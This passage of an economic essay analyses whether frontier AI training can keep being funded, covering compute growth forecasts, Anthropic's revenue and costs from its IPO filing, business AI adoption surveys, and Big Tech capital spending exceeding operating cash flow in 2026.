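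If funding stops growing, compute grows only as fast as chips improve, which is 1.4 times a year. Training systems would have grown about 2,000-fold from 2022 to 2028, but the next 2,000-fold increase would take another 22 years, until about 2050.

Readers of the essay objected that the slowdown would be milder. One noted that chip makers' profit margins are very high and would shrink if demand stopped growing, making chips cheaper. Nesov replied that removing every avoidable margin would cut the cost of a system by 60% at most, which, as a one-off cut, would save less than three of the 22 years. Another reader based the estimate on chip production instead of spending, and got growth of 1.56 times a year after the boom. Growth after 2028 would then be about 2.8 times slower than it is now, compared with 3.7 times slower in Nesov's estimate. The margin objection seems weak for the reason Nesov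 gave. The production estimate is harder to dismiss, but it still implies a large slowdown.

It is too early to judge this forecast. It was conditional on AI failing to become a transformative commercial success by about 2029, and the labs' revenue since the forecast has made that failure look less likely. Hardware has grown up to 2026 roughly as Nesov described. His 2028 system would equal about 15 million H100 chips, but Epoch AI expects Meta's very large Hyperion site to have the equivalent of 3.7 million by January 2028, so a single site may fall short, though a run spread over several sites might not. Nesov still expects growth to slow. In a later comment in *Vladimir Nesov's Shortform*, he wrote that language models will probably never grow in size faster than in the year to September 2026. The latest tenfold increase took one year, and he expects the next to take two years and the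 one after that four.

Epoch AI's *The case for multi-decade AI timelines* (Erdil, 2025) uses revenue to measure how close AI is to doing all remote-capable work. Such work accounts for about $7.4 trillion of American wages, which Erdil scaled up to roughly $20 trillion worldwide. Nvidia's revenue would reach that level in seven or eight years if it grew exponentially, but would take centuries if it continued the linear trend it had followed since early 2023. Erdil expected a timeline between the two. Revenue growth this fast usually slows, as it did for internet companies after 2000, so he assumed the growth rate would fall by about 30% with each doubling, which gave a median of about 20 years.

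The slowdown Erdil expected had not reached the labs by August 2026. You and Bye put annualized growth in the combined revenue of OpenAI and Anthropic at 3.1 times in 2024, 4.7 times in 2025 and 7.5 times in the first months of 2026. This counts only somewhat against Erdil's expectation, because he was forecasting Nvidia's revenue and would be surprised only if the industry kept doubling every year for eight years. You and Bye also see hints of slowing within 2026. The two labs nearly doubled their revenue in the first quarter, then took around four months to double it again.

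Erdil also observed that AI revenue per H100-equivalent chip had stayed at roughly $10,000 a year since ChatGPT appeared, even though models had become much better. He took this as a sign that AI wasn't becoming dramatically more productive. The implication for a lab's finances is less gloomy, because if revenue per unit of computing stays constant while computing gets cheaper, revenue grows faster than the cost of the chips. But customers would have to keep buying all the extra output at the old price, which slow adoption would more or less prevent.

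OpenAI expected its revenue to grow from over $10 billion in 2025 to $100 billion in 2028. Epoch AI's *OpenAI is projecting unprecedented revenue growth*, from October 2025, could find no company that had ever made that jump so quickly. If OpenAI fell short, it would probably have to scale back its plans for compute. The projection looks less outlandish now, since OpenAI's run rate had passed $40 billion by August 2026. Early in 2026, Epoch AI also extended the revenue growth rates of Anthropic (10 times a year) and OpenAI (3.4 times a year), and found that Anthropic would overtake OpenAI in the middle of the year. Epoch AI warned that this was an aggressive way to forecast and that both companies reportedly expected slower growth. Anthropic overtook OpenAI on schedule, as The Decoder's *AI startup revenue hits $80 billion* reported in June.

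*AI in 2030* draws the most hopeful conclusion from such trends. If revenue keeps growing as it has, investors will have clear evidence that each round of investment paid off before they fund the next, and spending hundreds of billions of dollars will no longer look like a gamble. But they will have to wait longer for that evidence as projects get bigger. Epoch AI's *Compute scaling will slow down due to increasing lead times* estimates that every tenfold increase in compute adds about a year between starting a project and selling the product. A trillion-dollar cluster would then arrive around 2035 instead of 2030. Funding would slow progress even if nobody refused to pay, because investors would want to see the returns on one cluster before ordering the next.

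### Revenue as a sign of how good the models are

In all of these forecasts except Erdil's, revenue matters because it pays for compute. In August 2026, Eli Lifland, Daniel Kokotajlo and Brendan Halstead of the AI Futures Project instead used revenue to forecast when AI companies will have an Automated Coder, an AI so useful for programming that the leading company would rather lose its human software engineers than stop using AI for coding. They had previously relied on the length of programming task that a model can complete, but nobody knows what length would correspond to an Automated Coder, and forecasters disagree about how fast the trend will bend upwards. A comment under *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026) had suggested in April that revenue might also be useful for this forecast, for instance if income from AI coding looked likely to pass the combined pay of all software engineers.

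The forecasters fit the annualised revenue of the leading AI developer to the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI), a score that combines many benchmarks. So far, revenue has grown tenfold for every 15 points of ECI. They extend that relation and then guess how much revenue a company would have when it first built an Automated Coder. Because the forecast ties revenue to capability instead of to the calendar, it accounts for a slowdown in data-centre construction or a speed-up from AI doing AI research.

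AI Futures Project acknowledges that revenue also depends on how much compute a company sets aside for customers and on its profit margins, and that even with those held constant, the relation between ECI and revenue might not stay exponential. Recent ECI growth of about 15 points a year would imply tenfold revenue growth, but the forecasters chose 5 to 7 times a year as their median for the present because they expect Anthropic's growth to slow soon. They give the most weight to a different measure, how much AI speeds up programmers at AI companies.

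Methods based on revenue, coding speed-up and task length all gave similar dates for the Automated Coder, which Kokotajlo saw as some reason for more confidence. The agreement is moderately reassuring at best, because the same three people chose the uncertain inputs for every method. They tried not to look at the results first, but acknowledge that they may have leaned towards their existing views without noticing.

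Using revenue as a sign of capability assumes that customers pay more when models improve, and slow diffusion would weaken that link. If hospitals and law firms take a decade to reorganise around existing models, revenue could level off while capability kept rising, and a forecaster who relied on the fit would wrongly conclude that the models had stopped improving. Comparing revenue with ECI would help distinguish slow adoption from stalled models. If both measures flattened, the models would more likely have stalled. If ECI kept rising by 14 points a year while revenue stayed flat, the models would still be improving, with the improvement funded by someone other than customers.

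## Can a small group of heavy users pay for frontier training?

A small group of customers could keep funding frontier AI if they spent enough, even if most of the economy hardly used it. Anthropic was roughly in this position in 2026. About a fifth of American firms used AI, and most companies in a large international survey found no effect on their earnings, but Anthropic's customers paid it enough to cover its research and development.

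### How far AI has spread

Every two weeks, the US Census Bureau asks a sample of businesses whether they have used AI. Between December 2025 and May 2026, 17% to 20% said they had (U.S. Census Bureau, *Large Firms With at Least 20 Employees Biggest AI Users*, 2026), and the share reached 22% in July. Large firms are more likely to use AI. In *The Microstructure of AI Diffusion* (2026), Bonney, Breaux and colleagues analysed a supplement to the same survey and found that 18% of firms used AI in the winter of 2025–26, but those firms accounted for 32% of employment. Among very large firms in information, professional services and finance, 50% to 60% used it. Most adopters used AI narrowly, with 57% confining it to three business functions or fewer.

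Older figures from the survey are hard to compare with these because the question changed. Until November 2025 the Bureau asked about AI used in "producing goods or services", and it now asks about any business function (Federal Reserve, 2026). Mint's *Investors expect AI use to soar. That’s not happening* used the old question that month to estimate an employment-weighted share of 11%, down a percentage point, and called demand "surprisingly flimsy". Bonney and colleagues got 32% with the new question weeks later. Adoption can't have tripled that quickly, so most of the difference probably comes from the wording. The slow rise from 18% to 22%, measured with a single wording, is a better guide.

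Other surveys find far more users but not much more effect. Klement (2026), in *High hopes*, discusses a survey of over 6,000 executives in four countries. Of their companies, 69% used AI, but average use was 1.5 hours a week, and the reported productivity gain over three years was 0.3%. Tinkoff, Van der Veken and colleagues (2026), in *The state of AI in 2026*, surveyed 1,719 people for the consultancy McKinsey in May and June. Nearly nine in ten worked for organisations that regularly used AI. Only 37% attributed any earnings before interest and tax to it, about the same share as a year earlier, and about 6% credited it with at least 5% of earnings and called its effect significant. (Over a third of these organisations had revenue above $1 billion, so they don't represent the average firm.)

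Widespread use can also bring in very little money. Goldman Sachs surveyed 2,473 graduates of its small-business training programme in August 2026 and found that 86% used AI, according to The Tribune's *AI adoption among US small businesses reaches 86 pc* (2026). But 73% of the users paid nothing or less than $100 a month, according to The Tribune's *AI adoption rises sharply among US small businesses* (2026). Matching one customer that spends $10 million a year would take more than 8,000 of these businesses paying $100 a month each.

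### What Anthropic earned and spent

Anthropic's revenue was $41 million in 2023, $386 million in 2024 and $4.59 billion in 2025, according to Daily Sabah (2026). In the first nine months of 2026 it was $33.2 billion.

| Period | Revenue | Compute and infrastructure | Compute as share of revenue | Operating result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2025 | $4.59bn | $7.3bn | 159% | −$8.06bn |
| January–March 2026 | $4.73bn | $3.4bn | 72% | −$1.67bn |
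| April–June 2026 | $11.56bn | $5.6bn | 48% | +$0.97bn |
| July–September 2026 | $16.96bn | $9.9bn | 58% | −$0.57bn |

(The compute figures for the first two quarters of 2026 are derived from the half-year total of $8.95 billion and the second quarter's $2.08 of revenue per dollar of compute. The first quarter's operating result is the half-year loss minus the second quarter's profit.)

Anthropic's compute costs fell from 201% of revenue in the first half of 2025 to 55% in the first half of 2026, The Indian Express (2026) reported. Anthropic had bought much of that compute 12 to 18 months ahead, according to Tom's Hardware, so the bill was largely fixed when demand surged. The improvement partly reversed in the third quarter, when Anthropic needed $5 billion of short-term compute, which costs much more than compute under multi-year contracts, and booked $2 billion of non-cash charges for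 its donation programme, as CNN Chile reported. After its first operating profit in the second quarter, Anthropic made a loss in the third. Without the donation charges, it would have made a profit of about $1.4 billion. The short-term compute is more worrying than the donation charges because Anthropic expects to use more of it in the near term.

Judging by the half-year accounts, revenue from customers covered Anthropic's whole research budget. Of $16.3 billion in revenue, Anthropic spent $2.4 billion on serving customers and $3.2 billion on sales, marketing and partnerships, including the fees that cloud companies charge for reselling Claude. That left $10.7 billion, or 66 cents of each dollar. Research and development cost about $9.7 billion, an estimate based on how far the gross margin fell when OnlyCFO moved half of that spending into the cost of serving customers. Anthropic made an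 operating loss only because its other overheads exceeded the remaining $1 billion or so. Its cash result was better, partly because it paid $2.2 billion of staff costs in shares, but its free cash flow would have been positive even without that saving.

So in those six months Anthropic didn't need outside capital to pay for better models, although the companies that rent chips to it had needed a lot of it.

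The net loss for the same period was $80.7 billion, more than a hundred times the operating loss. Convertible notes and similar instruments account for $72.4 billion of it, because they became worth more as investors valued Anthropic more highly. That increase counts as a loss but uses no cash, so it doesn't reduce the training budget. It does hurt existing shareholders, who own a smaller fraction of the company once the lenders swap their notes for shares.

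This charge grew from $1 billion in 2023 to $5.4 billion in 2024 and $34.3 billion in 2025 as Anthropic's valuation rose, according to Hindustan Times' *Anthropic’s IPO filing opens the books on what it costs* (2026). Asianet Newsable's *Anthropic IPO Filing Shows Customers Paying Over $1M A Year* (2026) reports $8.76 billion of "other expenses", which made up most of the rest of the half-year loss. CNN Chile attributes the equivalent nine-month item mainly to the accounting for Anthropic's financing agreements with partners. Over $1 billion of interest on Anthropic's cash offset a little of the loss.

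### OpenAI's less certain figures

OpenAI's figures for 2026 come from press reports and are unaudited, because the company has not published a prospectus. The Free Press Journal's *Anthropic's Revenue Run Rate Tops $65 Billion Ahead Of Expected IPO* (2026) cites a Bloomberg report that OpenAI's revenue had roughly doubled to $40 billion, from $20 billion at the end of 2025. These must be run rates, since the leaked accounts put OpenAI's revenue for all of 2025 at $13.07 billion.

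Press reports of run rates can be far off. In September the New York Times put Anthropic's above $100 billion, according to Financial Express' *Anthropic’s annualised revenue tops $100 billion ahead of possible November IPO* (2026). Anthropic later gave figures of about $71 billion for the end of September and $81 billion for the end of October, according to NDTV Profit's *Anthropic Run-Rate Revenue Jumps $10B To $81B*. Anthropic calculates its run rate by multiplying usage fees from the latest 28 days by 13 and adding 12 times its monthly subscription revenue. OpenAI may use a different method, and the two labs may also treat sales through cloud companies differently. Auditors don't normally check run rates or the part-year results in a prospectus, so only Anthropic's annual figures have had a full audit.

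Even with those cautions, the comparison suggests that the number of users is a poor guide to revenue. In October 2025, ChatGPT had more than 800 million weekly users, while Anthropic had just over 300,000 business customers, who supplied about 80% of its revenue, according to Newsmax's *Anthropic Aims to Nearly Triple Revenue in 2026* (2025). By the following summer, Anthropic's reported run rate was $65 billion, compared with $40 billion for OpenAI.

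### Who the heavy users are

More than 11,900 customers each brought Anthropic at least $100,000 in the year to September 2026, up from about 950 a year earlier. More than 1,900 of them brought in at least $1 million, and around 250 brought in at least $10 million. Over half of the Fortune 500, a list of America's largest companies, are among these customers, according to Cyprus Mail's *AI safety concerns and mounting losses shadow Anthropic’s landmark IPO* (2026). The Fortune 500 share is weak evidence of large revenue, because half of those companies spending $100,000 each would supply only $25 million.

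Anthropic's five largest customers supplied about 25% of its revenue in the first nine months of 2026, as Nolan (2026), in *Anthropic’s S-1 shows $16.3 billion in revenue*, reported. That works out at $8.3 billion, or an average of about $1.7 billion each. The trend is towards less concentration. The top five's share fell from 36% in the first quarter to 21% in the third, so their spending roughly doubled, from $1.7 billion to $3.6 billion, while everyone else's more than quadrupled, from $3.0 billion to $13.4 billion. (They may not be the same five companies in both quarters.)

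Nearly half of Anthropic's revenue comes through the cloud marketplaces of Amazon, Google and Microsoft, up from 11% in 2023. The buyers are mostly other companies, so these sales don't make its customer base more concentrated. But the cloud companies kept about 16 cents of each dollar they sold for Anthropic in 2025, according to a Reuters estimate in Business Standard's *Anthropic IPO prospectus lays bare deep dependence on Big Tech partners* (2026).

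Anthropic hasn't named its five largest customers or said how much of its revenue comes from software firms. Coding was its early focus and helped it win business customers. Tinkoff and colleagues found that technology companies were the most likely to use AI agents (systems that carry out multi-step work by themselves) in software engineering. Software is probably the largest use, but its share of the $33.2 billion is unknown.

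Customer retention gives a better idea of whether Anthropic is growing through deeper use or through new customers. Anthropic measures it by taking all customers who spent at least $1 in a quarter, except Pro and Max subscribers, and comparing their spending with what they spent a year later. In September 2026 retention was about 900%, meaning these customers' spending had grown about ninefold in a year.

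Anthropic had about $1.4 billion of revenue in the third quarter of 2025. If subscriptions made up 17% of that, as they did over the whole year, the other customers spent about $1.15 billion. Nine times that is $10.3 billion, or 61% of revenue in the third quarter of 2026. Excluding fewer subscribers could raise that share to as much as 73%. Most of Anthropic's growth over the year therefore came from customers it already had.

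This is good evidence for the deep-use view, but not as good as 900% sounds. A bank that spent $50 on a trial in August 2025 and $5 million twelve months later counts as an existing customer, though most people would say it adopted Claude in between. The measure is also net of losses, so it doesn't show how many customers left. If customers who supplied half the original revenue had left, Anthropic could still report 900% as long as the remaining customers' spending had grown eighteenfold.

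### Will they go on paying?

Heavy use could level off once the companies that want AI most have bought as much as they can use. Anthropic's revenue grew by 132% in the first quarter of 2026, 144% in the second and 47% in the third, according to Ekonomist's *Yapay zeka devi halka arz öncesi güncel finansal tablolarını açıkladı* (2026). Growth slowed sharply, but 47% a quarter would still multiply revenue 4.7 times in a year. The company's run rate rose from $71 billion to $81 billion in October, which implies about the same quarterly pace.

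The slowdown may have had causes other than market saturation. thezvi blames a run of unpopular Claude models at a time when OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra was impressive, and expects growth to recover with Opus 5.5. If that is right, some of the money went to another frontier lab, which hurts Anthropic but makes little difference to total funding for frontier AI. Anthropic told investors that customers wanted more than its compute could supply. If so, it hadn't saturated its market, but it was trying to sell shares when it said this.

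Customers' own accounts give more reason for doubt. About 20% of the people Tinkoff and colleagues surveyed said that the running costs of AI had constrained their use of it. OnlyCFO thinks Claude and other AI have quickly become the largest expense at every company, which is surely an exaggeration, and doubts that most customers' revenue is growing fast enough to justify the expense. A firm that can't find AI's effect in its earnings has a reason to cap the bill, and it can do so quickly. Muppidi and Hirsch (2026) reported in *Seven numbers that explain Anthropic’s business after IPO announcement* that around 80% of Anthropic's revenue in the first half of 2026 came from customers who pay by use, and that many have no long-term contract.

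But spending on AI can grow even if customers' earnings stay flat. In the McKinsey survey, 32% of respondents said their organisation had decided against buying some software because it could build the same thing with AI coding tools. A customer can move that money from a software company to an AI lab without changing its own profit. Most respondents also planned to increase their AI investment. The evidence so far favours continued growth in the near term, but none of it covers a recession or a year of budget cuts.

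Price competition is harder to judge. Open models, which anyone can download and run, limit what a lab can charge for work that they do well enough. Even so, Anthropic has so far kept 85 cents of each dollar after the cost of serving customers. Models less than six months old supplied over 80% of its third-quarter revenue, so an open model that matches only Anthropic's older models competes directly for less than a fifth of its sales. If open models were less far behind, they would compete for much more. Customers may also decide that last year's models are good enough for routine work.

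Anthropic says customers already pay about 40% less per task with Opus 5.5 than with Opus 5, because of a lower price and better efficiency, while its own margins hold. Customers therefore have to run about 1.7 times as many tasks to keep its revenue level. Scarcity may also be supporting the present margins, since a company with more demand than compute has little need to discount. Anthropic warns that margins could shrink as new hardware arrives before the revenue it is meant to support.

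Some of Anthropic's sales may be helping its competitors catch up. Between 5% and 7% of its revenue over the nine months, or roughly $2 billion, came from customers that Anthropic later found to be breaking its rules. OnlyCFO takes this to be mainly distillation, in which a developer trains its own model on another model's answers. That is plausible, but the figure also covers other violations, and Asianet Newsable's *Anthropic Heads Into IPO With $567M Operating Loss, 1,127% Revenue Growth* treats distillation's share of revenue as an open question. Revenue from distillation would be unusually fragile, because Anthropic is trying to stop the practice and loses the sale when it succeeds.

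The remaining worry is that customers are spending investors' money. Suppose a start-up sells a coding assistant to its users for $100 million a year, pays a lab $150 million for the model behind it, and covers the difference with venture capital. The lab reports $150 million of customer revenue, but a third of it is venture capital. If investors lose interest in AI, the lab loses that third just when it finds it harder to raise money itself.

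This may well have mattered in 2025, when two customers supplied 24% of Anthropic's revenue and its models were powering a boom in coding start-ups such as Cursor. By the first half of 2026 each of the two was below 10%, though a third customer had reached 11%. How much of the current revenue depends on venture capital is not public, but a stress test can put some limit on the possible loss. If all five of the largest customers had relied on investors' money and stopped buying in the third quarter, Anthropic would have lost $3.6 billion of revenue and kept $13.4 billion, still more than its second-quarter revenue. At the average margin after serving and selling costs, it would have had about $2.4 billion less for research that quarter. That would hurt, but Anthropic could cover several years of such losses from its November share sale, which the journalist Andrew Moran reported raised $81.3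 billion in all. The test leaves out the thousands of smaller start-ups among Anthropic's other customers, which a general loss of confidence would also hit.

### How far a narrow base can stretch

Nobody has forecast this revenue well, including Anthropic. The Decoder's *Anthropic is betting on an audacious leap* (2025) reported that in late 2025 the company was aiming for revenue of $15.2 billion in 2026 and $70 billion in 2028, with a gross margin as high as 77% by 2028. Within nine months it had more than doubled the 2026 revenue figure, and its margin in the first half of 2026 was already above the 2028 target. Overestimating revenue would be more dangerous. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, said in a podcast early in 2026 that if you buy compute for tenfold annual growth and get fivefold, "then you go bankrupt". Observer's *Dario Amodei Undeterred by Claude’s Growing Costs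 as Anthropic Begins IPO Journey* (2026) reports that Anthropic has since committed to pay $70.7 billion, almost all for compute, in the year to September 2027.

Reuters reported in 2026 that Anthropic projects revenue of $190 billion to $200 billion for 2028. If sales in the last quarter of 2026 stay at October's rate, revenue for the year will be about $54 billion, so the projection implies growth of about 1.9 times a year. That is near the bottom of the plausible range for growth in frontier research budgets, which is 1.8 to 3.5 times a year. Research and development took about 60% of revenue in the first half of 2026. If that share holds for the whole year and the budget then grows 1.8 times a year, it will take 53% of projected revenue in 2028, which customers could comfortably cover from the 66% left after serving and sales costs. If the budget grows 2.5 times a year, it will slightly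 exceed the entire projected revenue.

Heavy users can pay for frontier training at its 2026 cost, and perhaps for a couple of years of moderate growth. But on Anthropic's projection, they can't pay for a research budget that keeps multiplying by 2.5.

Paying for the infrastructure behind the labs takes much more revenue than paying for the labs' research. JPMorgan Chase estimated in 2025 that big technology companies would spend $5 trillion on AI infrastructure by 2030 and would need about $650 billion a year of AI revenue to make it worthwhile. If only the world's 2,000 largest companies paid, the average would be $325 million a year each. About 30% of the Global 2000, one list of such companies, pay Anthropic $100,000 or more, and only about 250 customers of any kind pay it over $10 million. Companies spending hundreds of millions each would have to use AI across most of their work, so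 they would need the slow reorganisation that Narayanan and Kapoor describe, even if small firms never adopted AI.

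## Can the largest technology companies pay from their other profits?

Until AI revenue reaches that scale, the companies that build the infrastructure can pay for much of it from businesses that were profitable before ChatGPT existed. Alphabet sells advertising on Google Search and YouTube, and Meta sells it on Facebook and Instagram. Amazon has its online store and non-AI cloud services, and Microsoft has Office and Windows. Together with Oracle, these companies generated $542.9 billion of operating cash flow in the first nine months of 2026 (Murugaboopathy, *Big Tech returns smallest share of cash to shareholders in 15 years*, 2026), about sixteen times Anthropic's revenue over the same period.

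### How advertising pays for a model

Google Services, which includes Search and YouTube, had operating income of $39.2 billion in the third quarter of 2026, according to Rijo (2026), in *Alphabet's free cash flow drops to negative $9.1bn despite $26.2bn profit*. Alphabet can spend that money on training its Gemini AI models without having to show that Gemini earned any of it. In earlier years it spent heavily on buybacks, in which a company buys and cancels its own shares so that each remaining share is a claim on more of the profits. Shareholders now fund AI by forgoing money they used to receive through those buybacks.

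Companies deduct the cost of equipment from profit gradually, as depreciation. Alphabet spent $51.4 billion on property and equipment in the quarter, but only $8.4 billion of depreciation counted against its profit. Operating income rose 30% from a year earlier, while free cash flow fell to minus $9.1 billion. The spending will reduce profits in later years. If the equipment lasts eight years on average, the roughly $200 billion that Alphabet plans to spend in 2026 will add $25 billion a year to its current depreciation of about $33 billion a year. Mark Schilsky, a technology specialist at JPMorgan, told clients that investors care far more about earnings per share than about free cash flow. If he is right, rising depreciation could worry them more than the cash deficits have.

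Meta's AI income is hard to separate from its older business because the company earns money from AI mainly by showing people more engaging posts and better-targeted ads. Meta (2026) reported third-quarter revenue 26% higher than a year earlier, although its daily users grew by only 3%. It showed 10% more ads and charged 14% more for each. Meta credits AI with substantial extra advertising revenue but gives no figure. Slow adoption by other firms would hardly affect this income, because Meta uses the AI itself. The company expects the frontier models from its Superintelligence Labs to take longer to earn a return, so for now advertising revenue pays for them.

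AI could also damage the business that funds it. Alphabet's managers have conceded that AI answers and the Gemini chatbot don't yet bring in as much advertising as traditional search links, according to a Financial Times report summarised in Finance.ua's *Техногиганты потеряли $900 млрд капитализации из-за ИИ*. The damage looks limited so far, since search revenue grew 12% in the third quarter.

### Labs of their own, or computing for others

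The four largest spenders had very different third quarters. Fitzgerald collected the spending plans below at the end of October in *Follow the CAPEX* (2026), and most of the cash figures come from 王 (2026), *五家科技巨头财报出炉，三家自由现金流为负*.

| Company | Capex, July–September 2026 | Free cash flow, same quarter | Capex plan for 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Alphabet | $51.4bn | −$9.1bn | $195–205bn |
| Meta | $34.9bn | −$2.1bn | $135–145bn |
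| Amazon | $75.9bn | −$33.5bn | $220bn |
| Microsoft | $45.2bn | +$18.6bn | $170bn |

(The companies define capex differently. Microsoft's figure includes some leased equipment, for instance.)

Alphabet and Meta train frontier models in their own labs. Even if no outside customer bought access to Gemini or Meta's Muse models, advertising profits could pay for the next versions, as long as the companies' leaders wanted them.

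Amazon and Microsoft also develop some models, but they mainly build computing capacity to rent to others, such as Anthropic. Amazon can use its other profits to buy chips years before it collects the rent on them. Those profits would fund Anthropic's research only if Amazon provided Anthropic with computing below cost or invested in the company. An independent lab with weak revenue therefore can't count on a cloud company's profits the way Google DeepMind can count on Alphabet's.

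Amazon's retail profits could not cover its capex. Its retail segments had operating income of $10.3 billion in the third quarter, according to Amazon (2026), less than a seventh of the company's capex. AWS, the cloud business, earned $17.8 billion. Microsoft has more to draw on, with $27.8 billion of quarterly revenue from cloud subscriptions to its office software, according to ChannelNews' *Microsoft : Azure bondit de 48 %*. Microsoft also repaid $4.85 billion of debt during the quarter and expects positive free cash flow for the full fiscal year to June 2027.

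Alphabet sells cloud computing and also develops its own AI models through DeepMind. Google Cloud doubled its revenue to $30.7 billion and earned $11.1 billion, partly by selling Google's own AI chips. Alphabet doesn't publish how much of its capital spending goes to DeepMind.

### Spending overtakes cash flow

In June 2026, Epoch AI calculated that the five companies' capex would exceed their operating cash flow around the third quarter of 2026, according to The Decoder's *Hyperscalers may soon be unable to fund their AI buildout*. Capex was growing by about 70% a year and operating cash flow by about 23%. The formula for when a lab's budget outgrows its customers' cash gives a similar date, with capex as the budget and operating cash flow as the cash. Murugaboopathy's figures imply operating cash flow of about $421 billion and capex of about $277 billion in the first nine months of 2025.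 At Epoch AI's growth rates, capex would overtake operating cash flow 1.3 years after the middle of that period (May 2025), in late August 2026.

The five companies' capex overtook their operating cash flow as projected. From January to September 2026, capex was $556.9 billion, $14 billion more than operating cash flow, compared with a surplus of $143.5 billion a year earlier. Capex had not exceeded cash flow before in data going back to 2011. Operating cash flow grew by 29%, faster than Epoch AI had assumed, but capex doubled. CryptoPotato's *Big Tech Spent $230B on AI* (2026) reports third-quarter capex of $230 billion and a deficit of $32 billion, citing the research arm of the cryptocurrency exchange Binance. The source is weak, but its figures fit the companies' own results. Together with the nine-month deficit, they imply that the companies were still in surplus over the first half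 of the year.

Some of the third-quarter deficit was temporary, because Alphabet paid a $5.2 billion European Union fine and put $3.2 billion into inventory. Without those, the five companies would still have been more than $20 billion short. Amazon accounts for the whole shortfall, since the other four together roughly broke even. Microsoft's surplus was partly luck, because some computing capacity from outside suppliers arrived late and capex was about $5 billion below plan.

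Analysts had expected the squeeze a little later. In July, Reuters compared their forecasts for 2027 with 2025 levels, Khaleej Times reported. The analysts expected annual capex to rise by $534 billion and operating cash flow by only $340 billion, or $1.57 of extra capex for each extra dollar of cash flow. The forecasts already assumed that AI would help cash flow grow, so a stall in AI revenue would make the ratio worse.

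In August, S&P Global Ratings, which assesses companies' ability to repay debt, made a longer-range forecast for six companies, the five plus SpaceX (which owns the lab behind the Grok models). It expected negative free cash flow in 2026 and 2027 and a recovery only in 2029, according to IT-Online. Microsoft's own forecast is more optimistic. S&P based the predicted recovery on the assumption that revenue growth will speed up and capex growth will slow around 2028. If adoption is slow, revenue growth won't speed up, and free cash flow will recover only if the companies cut their spending.

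### Buybacks stop and share sales begin

Buybacks were the easiest spending to give up. The five companies cut them by 83%, from $81.8 billion in the first nine months of 2025 to $13.6 billion in the same months of 2026. Alphabet and Meta together bought back $66.5 billion of shares in the 2025 period and none in the 2026 period. Dividends rose slightly, to $37 billion, because investors treat them as a commitment. The cut in buybacks freed $68 billion, but the companies can't repeat a saving that large, because stopping the remaining buybacks would free less than $14 billion over nine months, nearly all of it at Microsoft.

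The companies have found smaller savings elsewhere. Microsoft offered voluntary departure to about 60,000 employees, and Meta had 15% fewer staff in September than a year before. Meta also expects the yearly loss at Reality Labs, which makes its headsets and smart glasses, to fall from $18–19 billion to around $15 billion in 2027 as it moves investment towards AI.

Alphabet then switched from buying back shares to selling new ones. In June it increased its planned share offerings to $84.75 billion. In the third quarter it raised $12.4 billion by gradually selling stock at market prices and took on $28.7 billion of new debt. Buybacks had cut its share count by 9.5% between the end of 2020 and the end of 2025, which by itself raised earnings per share by about 2% a year, while issuing new shares lowers earnings per share.

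Meta's plan is even larger. In late October it set out to raise $97.5 billion, according to Arizona Daily Star's *Meta eyes record $97.5B equity raise for AI*, but most of that money will take a while to arrive:

- $12.5 billion comes from preferred shares, which pay a 6.5% annual dividend and turn into ordinary shares in 2029. Meta expected this money at once.
- $25 billion comes from ordinary shares sold through forward contracts, which fix the price now and deliver the cash later. Meta has until November 2027 to settle them, according to dpa-AFX's *Meta Upsizes Class A Stock Offering To $25 Bln* (2026).
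- Up to $60 billion would come from gradual sales starting in 2027, at whatever price the shares then fetch.

If Meta ran its third-quarter deficit of $2.1 billion every quarter, it would take more than eleven years to use up $97.5 billion, so the size of the plan suggests that Meta expects much larger deficits. Meta said in a filing that it may need to raise hundreds of billions of dollars over several years, according to EconoTimes' *Meta Reports Negative $2.12 Billion Free Cash Flow as AI Spending Rises* (2026).

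### Why shareholders find it hard to object

Shareholders who think a company is wasting money can normally vote out its directors, but the founders of Meta and Alphabet can block this because their shares carry extra votes.

Suppose a founder owns 13 of a company's 100 shares. Each of the founder's shares has ten votes, and each of the others has one. The founder then has 130 of the 217 votes, or 60%, while owning 13% of the company. Mark Zuckerberg controls Meta through shares of this kind. Google's founders, Larry Page and Sergey Brin, have long held about half of Alphabet's votes together in the same way.

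Selling new voting shares weakens this control. If the company in the example sells another 100 one-vote shares, the founder's 130 votes fall to 41% of the total. If the new shares carry no votes, the founder keeps 60%. Alphabet has had non-voting shares since 2014, and Meta plans to create some in January 2027. Meta says their purposes include raising capital and keeping Zuckerberg in charge. Meta warned in a filing that a proposed Californian tax on billionaires could force him to sell stock and reduce his voting power to about 53% or less, according to Sözcü's *Meta'nın kârı beklentinin yüzde 50 altında kaldı* (2026). If he had non-voting shares, he could sell those to pay the tax and keep his votes.

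Founder control protects AI spending best when a company uses its own cash, because founders can't make anyone buy new shares. Alphabet's stock fell 12.6% the day after its third-quarter results, its largest one-day fall since it listed. At a lower price, Alphabet has to sell a larger stake for each dollar it raises and issue more shares for each dollar of employee stock pay, which totaled $8.6 billion that quarter. The founders are therefore most exposed to investors' opinions now that both companies have begun to sell stock.

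But a company doesn't need a controlling founder to spend heavily. Amazon's shares carry one vote each and nobody holds a majority, yet it has by far the largest deficit of the four. Its shareholders have objected mainly by selling, and the shares fell about 7% after its results. Founder control would matter more if investors at all four companies demanded cuts, because Amazon and Microsoft would probably have to reduce spending first.

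### If AI revenue stalls

The five companies' capex for 2026 comes to about $800 billion, including the four largest companies' fourth-quarter plans of $232 billion and a typical quarter for Oracle. Their operating cash flow should reach about $750 billion. They don't disclose how much of it comes from AI, so any split is a guess. Suppose $250 billion comes from AI and cloud services and stops growing, while the other $500 billion grows by 10% a year, close to the recent growth of Google's advertising. Suppose also that they pay $50 billion a year in dividends.

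| Year | Operating cash flow | Left after dividends | Gap if capex grows 30% a year | Gap if capex grows 70% a year |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2027 | $800bn | $750bn | $290bn | $610bn |
| 2028 | $855bn | $805bn | $547bn | $1,507bn |
| 2029 | $916bn | $866bn | $892bn | $3,065bn |

The companies also hold cash, including $82 billion at Meta. If they could spare a total of $400 billion, it would cover the gap until early 2028 with 30% growth, or until about September 2027 with 70%. According to 王, the industry expects capex of about $1.3 trillion in 2027, which is closer to the 70% case. *Capex to Consume Nearly All Hyperscaler Operating Cash Flow in 2026* (Saxena, 2026) quotes an analyst with a milder forecast for the four largest companies, of $1.8 trillion in capex through 2028 and a gap of $600 billion. If that period begins in 2026, however, the forecast leaves only about $1.1 trillion for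 2027 and 2028 combined, well below the companies' present pace.

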